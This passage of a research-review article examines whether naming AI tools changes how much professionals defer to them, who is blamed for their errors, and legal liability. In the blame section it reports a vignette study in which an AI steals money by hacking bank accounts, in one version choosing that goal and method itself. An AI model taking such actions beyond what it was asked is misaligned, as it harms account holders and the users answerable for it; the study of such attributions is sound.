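| Pixie | 90% | 69 | 69% |
| Plain | 60% | 62 | 46% |
| Pixie | 60% | 65 | 54% |

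Participants rated the plain AI's influence 15 points higher when it was accurate than when it was not, but for Pixie the gap was only 4 points. They therefore seemed to adjust less to Pixie's performance, a sign of poorer trust calibration. The difference between the two gaps was significant (p = 0.042), but each group had only 11 people, and the scale measures only how much influence people thought the AI had.

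Bailey interprets the results as a warning about overtrust in unreliable AI, but the participants' scores don't support that interpretation well. The human teammate was right only 30% of the time, while even the weaker AI was right 60% of the time. A participant who always copied that AI would have scored higher than either group did. The inaccurate Pixie's extra influence may therefore have helped, because people who discounted the AI often had a worse adviser to turn to.

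In an office, the alternative to a poor AI answer is often an expert's own judgement or the original document, so the same weak response to mistakes could do real damage. If an update made Elsa less accurate, reviewers who adjusted slowly would keep accepting its summaries when they would do better to read the reports themselves.

Talay's *Is Your Co-Worker Human Enough to Trust?* describes a University of Leeds experiment on hiring, a more familiar kind of work. Participants act as HR professionals and choose between job candidates with help from either a human-like avatar or a basic chatbot, each with high or lower accuracy. The experiment measures reported trust, how often people follow the AI, how quickly they decide and physical signs of stress. Talay's summary gives no results. To answer the question about bad tools, the analysis would need to count agreement with right and wrong recommendations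 separately.

### When the tool is kind

Language models can now adapt their tone to the person using them. Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, built a system that uses phone and wearable data to predict whether a cannabis user is intoxicated, and explains the prediction to a clinician. One version also analysed the clinician's facial expressions and messages, and adjusted its tone and level of detail in response. The 33 participants each tried both versions and rated the adaptive one clearer and more trustworthy. Only four were clinicians or other medical experts.

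Sorin and Klang (October 2026) objected in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI* that empathy might make wrong advice harder to reject as well as right advice easier to accept. Participants had only rated the system, and nobody had tested whether they spotted its errors. Bae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) agreed in *Authors’ Reply* that their data neither show overreliance nor rule it out.

Some participants also noticed that the empathic version changed the focus of its answers, and was sometimes so supportive that it didn't address the clinical question. Telling a tool to be warm can make its answers worse, whereas giving it a name doesn't change them. Researchers who compare a warm tool with a neutral one therefore need to keep the clinical content the same. Otherwise, they can't tell whether people are reacting to the tone or to a different answer.

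Sorin and Klang propose doing this with both correct and incorrect advice, and recording people's decisions before and after they see it. If empathy improves understanding, people should accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. If it only persuades, they may accept more of both. For example, if a reviewer accepts 60 of a tool's 80 right answers and 8 of its 20 wrong ones, better understanding might change those numbers to 70 and 5, while persuasion alone might change them to 70 and 14. Bae and colleagues would also compare clinicians with different levels of expertise, because people often consult such a system when they can't judge whether its advice is right.

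## How large could a name effect be beside other causes of deference?

Professionals often accept wrong advice from AI tools that have no first name or persona. In experiments with doctors, wrong advice has lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten percentage points or more. Telling doctors that the same advice came from a person instead of an AI has made much less difference. Giving an AI a first name is a smaller change than presenting its advice as a person's, so its effect on deference is probably small too. Even a small effect can lead to many errors when thousands of people use the tool.

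### Doctors who followed wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who each diagnosed six invented cases in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wanted to, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors had access to six correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six.

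The doctors who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some incorrect ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% range of 8 to 20. Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other half, the gap on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

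The trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) separates the two by including clinicians who worked alone. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with the AI. With wrong advice, they missed about one in six of the diagnoses they would otherwise have got right. When the software withheld some of its predictions, accuracy on these cases recovered to 62%, although clinicians then missed more conditions.

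*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with much larger figures. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they said was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. This again compares wrong advice with right advice, and a real product might be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

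Doctors may keep following an AI even when their own results contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an experimental drug. An AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, since the recovery rate in both groups was 70% with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered.

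The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. With 30 patients in each group, about ten more of the others went untreated and five fewer recovered. At the end, the doctors still judged the drug more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, rating it 70 out of 100 for them and 51 for the others.

The doctors knew only that this system was an AI, so a tool needs neither a name nor a persona to get this much deference. Their ratings of its reliability also didn't predict how closely they followed its labels. Most research on trust in medical AI would miss this kind of gap between opinion and behaviour. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review by Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), 41 of the 57 healthcare studies that measured trust relied mainly on self-reports.

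### Doctors who ignored right advice

Professionals don't always defer, and two studies of skin doctors show how much their behaviour can vary. In both, doctors answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a language model that cites medical literature, with 46 doctors from 21 countries. Doctors switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% because CORA corrected far more mistakes than it caused.

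In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one on the AI's advice in only 10% of cases. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 86% of cases. These doctors resisted wrong advice better, but they ignored nearly all the advice that would have corrected them.

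The two studies differed by 54 points on adoption of right advice and by 21 points on resistance to wrong advice. It isn't clear what caused these gaps, because the studies used different tools, questions and participants. No study of a first name has found a difference close to either one.

Doctors have also made too little use of language models that outperformed them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial, from 2026, in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. They still didn't reliably beat the AI alone.

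Medical Economics reports that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained experts. Trust also depends on the stakes. In a survey of 57 hospital clinicians, 75% said they would trust an AI's recommendation for a stable patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*).

Blind copying may be less common in real clinics than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of a patient with notes by doctors who hadn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that doctors weren't adopting the chatbot's text wholesale. The comparison doesn't show whether they caught the chatbot's mistakes.

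Low error rates from such studies can also understate how often people defer to an AI when it is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an AI's error in only 0.2% of observations, but this is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right and there was no error to adopt. A pathologist who accepted every error from a tool that was wrong once in 500 cases would also have a rate of 0.2%. Chanda and colleagues' figure, by contrast, covers only cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong.

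### Time pressure and convincing answers

Evidence from pathology is mixed on whether time pressure makes people defer more to AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, though their estimates were less accurate under pressure. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes another effect in pathology, in which an AI's wrong estimate matches the expert's own and so seems to confirm the mistake, and it found that time pressure weakened this effect.

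How convincing an answer looks may matter more. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether CORA's citations supported its answers. When CORA's answer was wrong and doctors thought no citation supported it, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

This is a difference of 57 points, but the researchers didn't randomly assign the citations, so the citations may account for only part of it. A wrong answer with a relevant citation may be more plausible to begin with, and a doctor who already finds the answer persuasive may read the citation more generously.

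A confident tone could have a similar effect, since readers may take fluent writing as a sign that the model is sure. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no studies that tested it directly. The nearest evidence is about explanations. Of 53 healthcare studies of explanations or uncertainty measures, Strong and colleagues count 38 in which these helped people understand the AI or diagnose more accurately. But 22 also found that the format mattered, with some styles adding to mental workload or leading people to rely too much on the AI because it seemed more certain than it was. Explanations also don't reliably protect people from bad advice. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that *AI Consilium* cites, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

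### The same advice from an AI or a person

The research closest to a test of renaming keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and others that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing on par with experts in the field.

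Radiologists were 40% more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors were 38% more accurate (both figures appear to be percentage points). The source of the advice had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it came from CHEST-AI, but they still followed it. Of the other doctors, 42% misjudged both cases that came with wrong advice.

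The result doesn't rule out an effect of the source. For doctors who weren't radiologists, an effect of about 16 percentage points is still within the published margins of error in situations where they would get half of the diagnoses right. Each doctor also received only two wrong suggestions, which gives little information about how the source affected overreliance in particular.

In a follow-up experiment, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 doctors only correct advice (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). Radiologists were about 3% more accurate when the advice carried the AI label, and the other doctors about 4%. Neither difference was significant, but across all the doctors the AI label significantly improved accuracy on X-rays without markings to show where the problem was. Since all the advice was correct, these doctors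 gained by deferring, and the experiment can't show whether the AI label would also have made them accept more errors.

Source labels seem to affect how people rate advice more than whether they think someone should take it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated the same advice a little under 0.3 standard deviations lower for reliability and empathy when they thought an AI had helped write it. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* compared a human nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT. The source explained about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice and about 1% in whether they thought a character in a story should take it.

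Auditors have shown a clearer preference for people. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied what auditors do when evidence from their own firm contradicts a client's accounts. According to an earlier draft, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, the 170 auditors read that a bank had probably set aside too little money for bad loans, which made its profits look too high. The evidence came from either the audit firm's valuation specialists or its AI system, and the researchers described its accuracy and reliability in identical words.

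Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the bank's figures when the evidence came from the AI, particularly when the bank had used relatively objective data in its own estimate. In the draft, the AI's evidence lost influence only when the bank had used such data. Too little deference could cause harm here, because an auditor who discounts the firm's evidence may let a client publish inflated profits.

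More recent work suggests that auditors' reluctance depends on what they think the software can do. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) told some auditors that their firm's algorithm learned from new data and others that it stayed fixed. When the value of a patent was very uncertain, auditors relied more on the learning algorithm. A second experiment, in which people acted as accounting managers, had the same result. The research has since appeared in *The Accounting Review*. Unlike the name "Elsa", the description "learning" gives auditors information about the software that could justify relying on it.

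### Does it matter who stands behind the tool?

When an organisation gives its staff an AI tool, it implicitly vouches for the tool. Researchers have rarely tested how much this backing matters. Commerford and colleagues, for example, told auditors that both the specialists and the AI belonged to the firm, so their experiment can't show what the firm's backing added.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie, published in 2024 and described in the Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026). They asked 115 financial executives to value a patent for a fictional company. The executives read that the company used either human specialists or an AI system for its own valuations, and that the outside auditor had used either a person or an AI.

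Executives whose company used AI moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when an AI had produced it than when a person had, a difference of about $1 million in the patent's value. Executives whose company used only human specialists found the AI's valuation almost as reasonable as a person's.

An employer's own use of AI may therefore make staff more willing to accept AI output from elsewhere. The ALEX-3 experiment showed a similar pattern, as the label seemed to matter only to managers whose companies already had AI on the organisation chart. But using AI isn't quite the same as endorsing a particular tool. And because a patent has no single correct value, the patent experiment can't show whether the executives relied on the AI too much.

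Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, sets out a more direct test. Members of the public receive the same investment recommendation from either a bank-linked or an independent adviser, and the researcher measures how far their portfolios depart from it. The February 2026 draft labels its results as simulated placeholders, so it offers a design but no findings yet. Even the final results would concern a bank's customers, who can go elsewhere, rather than staff whose employer expects them to use a tool.

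No experiment seems to have tested the effect of a regulator's approval alone. At the FDA, that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of the employer's backing, because the agency that vouches for Elsa is both regulator and employer.

### Which comparisons are fair?

These studies measured different things, so their figures can't be ranked against each other. A comparison with the effect of a first name is fairest when the advice stays the same, participants are randomly assigned to a version, and the researchers count decisions instead of opinions.

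| What changed | Effect | Participants | Fair comparison with a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in half the cases, instead of right advice throughout | Diagnostic score 14 points lower | 44 doctors | No, the advice changed |
| Wrong advice instead of none | Accuracy 10 points lower | Clinicians | No, the advice changed |
| A citation seemed to support a wrong answer | Doctors kept their own right answer 57 points less often | 46 doctors | No, not randomly assigned |
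| Time pressure | Switched to wrong answers about as often, but made larger errors | Pathology experts | Partly, the working conditions changed |
| Company uses AI itself | Moved nearly 20% closer to an AI's figure than to a person's | 115 financial executives | Partly, there was no right answer |
| Human source instead of AI | No significant effect on accuracy | 265 doctors | Yes, the closest match |
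| Tool presented as an AI employee with a name | Share of errors caught changed by between −4 and +4 points | 813 managers | Yes, but the job changed too |
| First name for a robo-adviser | Likelihood of following advice 10.5 points lower | 108 MBA students | It is a name effect, but on ratings |

The effects of wrong advice show how much deference there is for a name to increase or reduce, but they don't show that wrong advice is another cause of deference. A careful doctor who can't check an answer may reasonably follow an AI that is usually right, and will then be wrong whenever the AI is.

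The comparison between Dr. S. Johnson and CHEST-AI is a better guide to the size of a name effect. Doctors who believed a human expert had written the advice had a much stronger reason to treat its source as a person than FDA staff have with Elsa, which they know is software. If that belief didn't noticeably change how often doctors were right, adding a first name to the same software probably changes it even less. Giving ALEX-3 both a name and a job also had almost no effect on the share of errors that managers caught when reviewing its documents.

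This argument isn't conclusive, because the human label might have had opposing effects that cancelled out, as those of the word "teammate" partly did, and a first name might trigger only one of them. The experiment with X-rays was also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Still, a name effect of a few percentage points on the share of errors staff accept would fit all of this evidence, while an effect of 20 points would be surprising.

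### Two points, ten thousand times a day

Suppose an organisation's staff review 10,000 of a tool's answers every day, and 5% of them are wrong. Under the name "Document Assistant", staff accept 40% of the wrong answers, so 200 errors get through. Under "Elsa", they accept 42%. The extra errors are the number of answers, times the share that are wrong, times the change in acceptance:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 10 a day

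Over 250 working days, that adds up to 2,500 extra errors. No single reviewer would notice, because someone who checks 20 answers a day would let through only one extra error every 50 working days. None of the experiments with doctors or auditors described here was large enough to detect a two-point change reliably.

With the same numbers, a change of one percentage point in the tool's accuracy would matter more than its name. If an update reduced the share of wrong answers from 5% to 4%, staff who accept 42% of wrong answers would let through 168 errors a day instead of 210. The update would prevent 42 errors a day, about four times as many as the name added. An update that raised the share to 6% would add 42 errors a day.

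A name that makes staff accept more wrong answers would probably make them accept more right ones too. There are 9,500 right answers a day, so if the share that staff rejected fell by just one percentage point, they would make 95 fewer needless corrections while letting through 10 more errors. The organisation would benefit overall unless an accepted error did more than nine and a half times as much harm as a needless correction, as a missed death in a drug's safety reports almost certainly would.

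## Who gets the blame when a named tool is wrong?

In experiments, people blame an AI slightly more for a mistake when it has a name and a human life story. They don't reliably blame the people involved any less, and someone who works with an AI may take more of the blame than someone who works with a colleague. The tool's name makes no difference to who is legally liable.

### One missing allergy

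Suppose Clara, a program that drafts discharge letters, leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. A hospital doctor signs the letter without noticing, the family doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The question "Who was responsible?" can mean four things here.

Causal responsibility means having helped to bring about the harm. Clara's omission and the doctor's signature both contributed to the harm, because a correct letter or a careful check would have prevented it. Blame is a moral judgement that someone did wrong. Staff might blame the doctor, the managers who bought the program or the company that made it, and some might say that "Clara got it wrong". Accountability to an employer means having to explain a decision and face the consequences, which the doctor can do and Clara can't. Legal liability is the duty to compensate the patient, which usually falls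 on the hospital.

The doctor could therefore blame Clara and still expect a manager to hold them responsible. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues that clinicians cannot pass their accountability to a tool, because a tool has no capacity for ethical judgement. That argument is about who should answer for a mistake, and colleagues on the ward may see it differently.

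### Tay and Tony

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, describes three studies from early 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Participants judged other people's cases, most of them based on real incidents. In the first study, 180 people divided responsibility among an AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI only 8% on average. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but this correlation doesn't establish causation.

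In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines, or one that had censored important news. Some participants read a version in which the AI had a life story. The vaccine program, for example, was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and had a dog. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI's fault at 3.0 with a life story and 2.4 without one. They didn't blame anyone else less. Their ratings of the company's fault rose slightly, from 5.6 to 6.0, though chance could explain that.

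In the third study, 101 participants had to split 100% of the blame for an AI showing violent videos to a three-year-old. When the AI was "Tony", a fun-loving guitarist who could make intentional decisions, they gave it 10% of the blame, compared with 6% for an unnamed AI. The company's share fell from 29% to 23%. The closest equivalent to staff who review a tool's output was the team that made the final decisions about which videos were safe, and it received about 30% either way.

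The fall in the company's share is weak evidence that a human-like AI protects anyone from blame. When shares must add up to 100%, assigning more blame to the AI necessarily reduces the share left for others. The same problem affects the shares that managers assigned for ALEX-3's documents. Joo also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.09 for both the AI and the company. The name was also a small part of what made Tay and Tony seem human.

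Other studies differ on whether blaming one party reduces the blame on another. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that it did, but their participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine.

People also hold AIs responsible when the AIs have few human features. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people assigned responsibility to AI assistants as well as their users, even though they saw the assistants as tools. They held an assistant that spoke no more or less responsible than one that communicated by touch. Earlier robot research suggested that human-likeness mattered more. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task.

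In the most recent study, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in imaginary cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as the loss of a business's data. About 36% gave the AI itself some of the fault. Jurors who saw more of a mind in AI gave it only slightly more of the fault, and the correlations (about 0.1) could be due to chance. But the questions about minds concerned the AI systems jurors use every day, so the study could have missed a stronger link between blame and how jurors saw the AI in the case.

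### When the mistake is your own

Joo's participants and the mock jurors judged strangers. An employee who has approved a bad summary has more reason than they did to look for an excuse.

Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, tested this with imagined wrongdoing. In one experiment, some participants read that they had kept $8 out of $10 and given a stranger $2, after consulting an AI called Delphi that gives moral advice. Others read that someone called Riley had done this. Everyone rated the decision on scales from −50 to 50, where lower scores meant more blame. Participants judged themselves more leniently than others judged Riley when Delphi had labelled the split ethical (−12 against −21), but more harshly when Delphi had labelled it unethical (−18 against −13).

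Dong and Bocian conclude that people use an AI's responsibility to excuse themselves. But participants in this experiment never rated how responsible Delphi was, and none received the same advice from a person, whose approval might have been just as good an excuse.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, did compare an AI with a person, and found a pattern that seems to go in the opposite direction. Their four studies, with 1,801 participants, described a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was a person, and their partner was either an AI system or a second person. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the first person's).

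| Whose responsibility | Partner was an AI | Partner was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Their own, first study | 48 | 41 |
| Another employee's, serious harm | 65 | 51 |
| Another employee's, minor harm | 65 | 54 |
| Their own, third study | 59 | 48 |
| Their own, fourth study | 56 | 45 |
| Another employee's, fourth study | 64 | 55 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human who worked with an AI. The fourth study also casts doubt on the idea that AI is an especially useful excuse. Participants gave themselves 8 points less responsibility than they gave another employee when the partner was an AI, and 10 points less when the partner was a colleague.

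Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to people's belief that the human had more freedom to choose than the AI. In the second study, this belief statistically accounted for 5 of the 12 points between the two kinds of team. How much of a mind people saw in the partner did not explain the difference. The researchers measured these beliefs rather than assigning them, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern.

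The results also suggest a rough limit on a name's effect, since even replacing the AI with a person reduced the first team member's share by only 7 to 14 points.

*Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems* (Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso, 2025) seems to contradict this. Its 321 participants judged shared decisions, either as the person involved or as an onlooker, and tended to assign more responsibility to the AI than to the human. Both findings can be true, as in the first bank study, where people who worked with the AI gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility but still kept more for themselves than people who worked with a colleague did.

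### The nearest human

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people often blame a human who had little control over what an automated system did. On the website of EPIC, a network for ethnographers, Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, though, the technology is protected at the expense of "the nearest human operator". Elish draws on high-profile accidents and their media coverage, which show that this can happen, but not how often it does.

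Experiments support part of the argument. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (2024) found that people blame a human more if that human could in theory have taken control, even without time to do so. A rule that a doctor must approve every letter may have a similar effect, because colleagues can point to the doctor's signature even if the doctor had only seconds to check each letter. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who saw examples of AI misbehaving often also faulted the user for writing poor instructions or not switching to another AI.

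The mock jurors show where blame may go when the AI can't take it. After their first verdict, they learned that an AI cannot legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the company that provided the AI, its user and the victim. One juror's verdicts changed like this:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second verdict | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

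The company's share fell, even though the juror had 15% to reassign. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), the company did not take on all of the AI's share. That count includes jurors who only scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found that blame had moved from the company to the user or the victim in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%).

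### What decides between the two patterns?

Blame seems to depend heavily on who chose the harmful action. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read that an AI had stolen money by hacking into bank accounts. They rated the blame of the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100, so they could rate both as highly to blame.

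| What the user asked for | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Money, by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Money, by any method | 50 | 74 |
| Neither, as the AI chose the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Carro and Lagnado also reversed the roles. A person who hacked into accounts on an AI's instructions received about 87 points of blame, far more than the 47 for an AI that did so on a person's instructions. Following the AI's instructions therefore did little to excuse the person. When the researchers added a careless developer to the story, participants held the user less responsible but did not hold the AI less responsible.

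These stories involved a crime, and nobody in them had the job of checking the AI's work. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) describes a situation closer to a reviewer's. In a game about picking mushrooms with an AI's help, blame depended on who seemed obliged and able to prevent the mistake. People who could have recognised the AI's wrong answer tended to blame themselves more. In *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, Schoenherr and Thomson (2024) asked university students to judge automation failures from the outside, as an auditor might. Carro and Lagnado cite this work as evidence that autonomy and control affect blame.

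If the doctor had told Clara to leave out allergies, nearly everyone would blame the doctor. If Clara left out the allergy without being told to, people who focus on where the mistake came from may blame Clara or its developer, while those who focus on who should have caught it will blame the doctor. Managers, auditors and journalists are likely to blame the doctor, because checking the letter was the doctor's job, though the doctor has a motive to focus on where the mistake came from.

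A personal name doesn't change the doctor's duty to check or ability to spot the mistake. It could still affect who gets blamed if it made Clara seem to act independently.

### Does shifted blame lead to weaker checking?

A name could increase deference if it shifts responsibility to the tool and staff check less when they expect to answer for less. There is good evidence that accountability can affect how carefully people think, but Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, found that the benefit depends on the conditions. People think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves to someone who is well informed, whose opinion they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. People who learn this only afterwards tend to defend what they have already done.

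*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested whether accountability affects automation bias. Students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed problems or gave wrong instructions. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. The researchers decided who would be accountable, so this is evidence that accountability caused the difference.

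Results from professional pilots were less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more.

None of these experiments varied a tool's name, and the aids were much simpler than a language model. In the experiments on blame, participants answered questions about mistakes that had already happened, and their checking wasn't measured. Shifted blame would weaken checking only if the name made staff feel less accountable before they started a review. A doctor who would later say "Clara got it wrong" may still read the letter carefully for fear of a complaint.

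Managers with AI on their organisation chart took less responsibility for ALEX-3's documents and missed more errors. They may have checked less because they felt less responsible, or they may have checked less for some other reason and then found it convenient to hold the AI responsible, as Dong and Bocian's results would suggest.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the name and the accountability independently. They would tell some doctors in advance that they must personally justify each letter, and tell others nothing. If the name "Clara" weakened checking only among the doctors who weren't told, the likely cause would be a loss of accountability. If it weakened checking equally in both groups, the cause would probably be something else, such as a belief that Clara is competent. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a link between accountability and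 checking, but not the claim that a name weakens accountability.

### The organisation is liable

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow this for trips already taken. Air Canada refused Moffatt's refund request.

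The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which it said amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on what the chatbot was called, though the decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned a chatbot for customers rather than staff.

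Nguyen and colleagues explain that American law also doesn't treat an AI as a legal person, so a victim can't sue it or collect money from it. Calling it an employee wouldn't help the organisation either. If a court accepted the comparison, the employer would take on the AI's entire share of the liability, as it does for a human employee. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury gave an employee 19% of the fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two, and the 64% total passed the 60% threshold at which the employer could have to pay the full damages.

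Newer laws also divide liability among people and companies. A 2026 Colorado law covers discrimination claims over important decisions that automated systems have influenced, and splits fault between the system's developer and the organisation that used it. In the European Union, strict liability will apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product will have to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

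## How should an organisation choose a tool's name and identity?

An organisation is responsible for its AI tool's mistakes whatever it calls the tool, so it should choose a name that helps staff catch them. The evidence doesn't show that a first name generally makes people check less carefully. A name that describes the tool's job is still safer where mistakes could do serious harm, because it avoids some practical problems and has few drawbacks. A human job title is harder to justify. How the organisation arranges the checking probably matters more than the name.

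### Five kinds of name

The table lists the options from least to most human-like. The example is a hospital program that drafts discharge summaries, the letters family doctors receive about their patients' hospital stays.

| Option | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional name | Discharge Summary Drafter | States the job, and so hints at what the tool isn't for (judgement) | Long, and easy to confuse with similar tools (judgement) |
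| Acronym | DSD | Quick to say and type (judgement) | Means nothing to new staff (judgement) |
| Brand name | Copilot | Staff may know the product and can look up its documentation (judgement) | One brand can cover several products, and staff may bring an opinion they formed elsewhere (judgement) |
| First name | Grace | Easy to remember (judgement); raised trust in one experiment with a robo-adviser (evidence) | May suggest abilities the tool lacks (judgement); lowered reliance in another experiment, which is a drawback if the tool is good (evidence) |
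| First name and job title | Grace, discharge coordinator | Made more managers comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee (evidence) | Managers with AI on their organisation chart caught fewer errors (weak evidence from a subgroup) |

Functional names can mislead too. "Discharge Summary Checker" would suggest that the summary has already been checked, whereas "Drafter" suggests unfinished work that someone still has to read. No experiment has compared those two words, but auditors relied more on an algorithm when researchers described it as learning from new data. The wording of a functional name may therefore matter as much as the choice between a functional name and a first name.

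The word "robot" is probably best avoided. Meike Zehnle, Christian Hildebrand and Ana Valenzuela analysed 440 experiments with more than 76,000 people, according to Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*. Labels that emphasised a physical body, such as "robot", provoked much more negative responses than other labels for AI. The participants were consumers, though, and a label that people like doesn't necessarily help them spot errors.

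A tool's name doesn't show which model is running unless it includes a version number. Critics sometimes raise this as an objection to first names such as "Grace", but it applies equally to descriptive names such as "Discharge Summary Drafter", because the supplier can replace the software while either name stays on the screen. An organisation can add a version number to any name.

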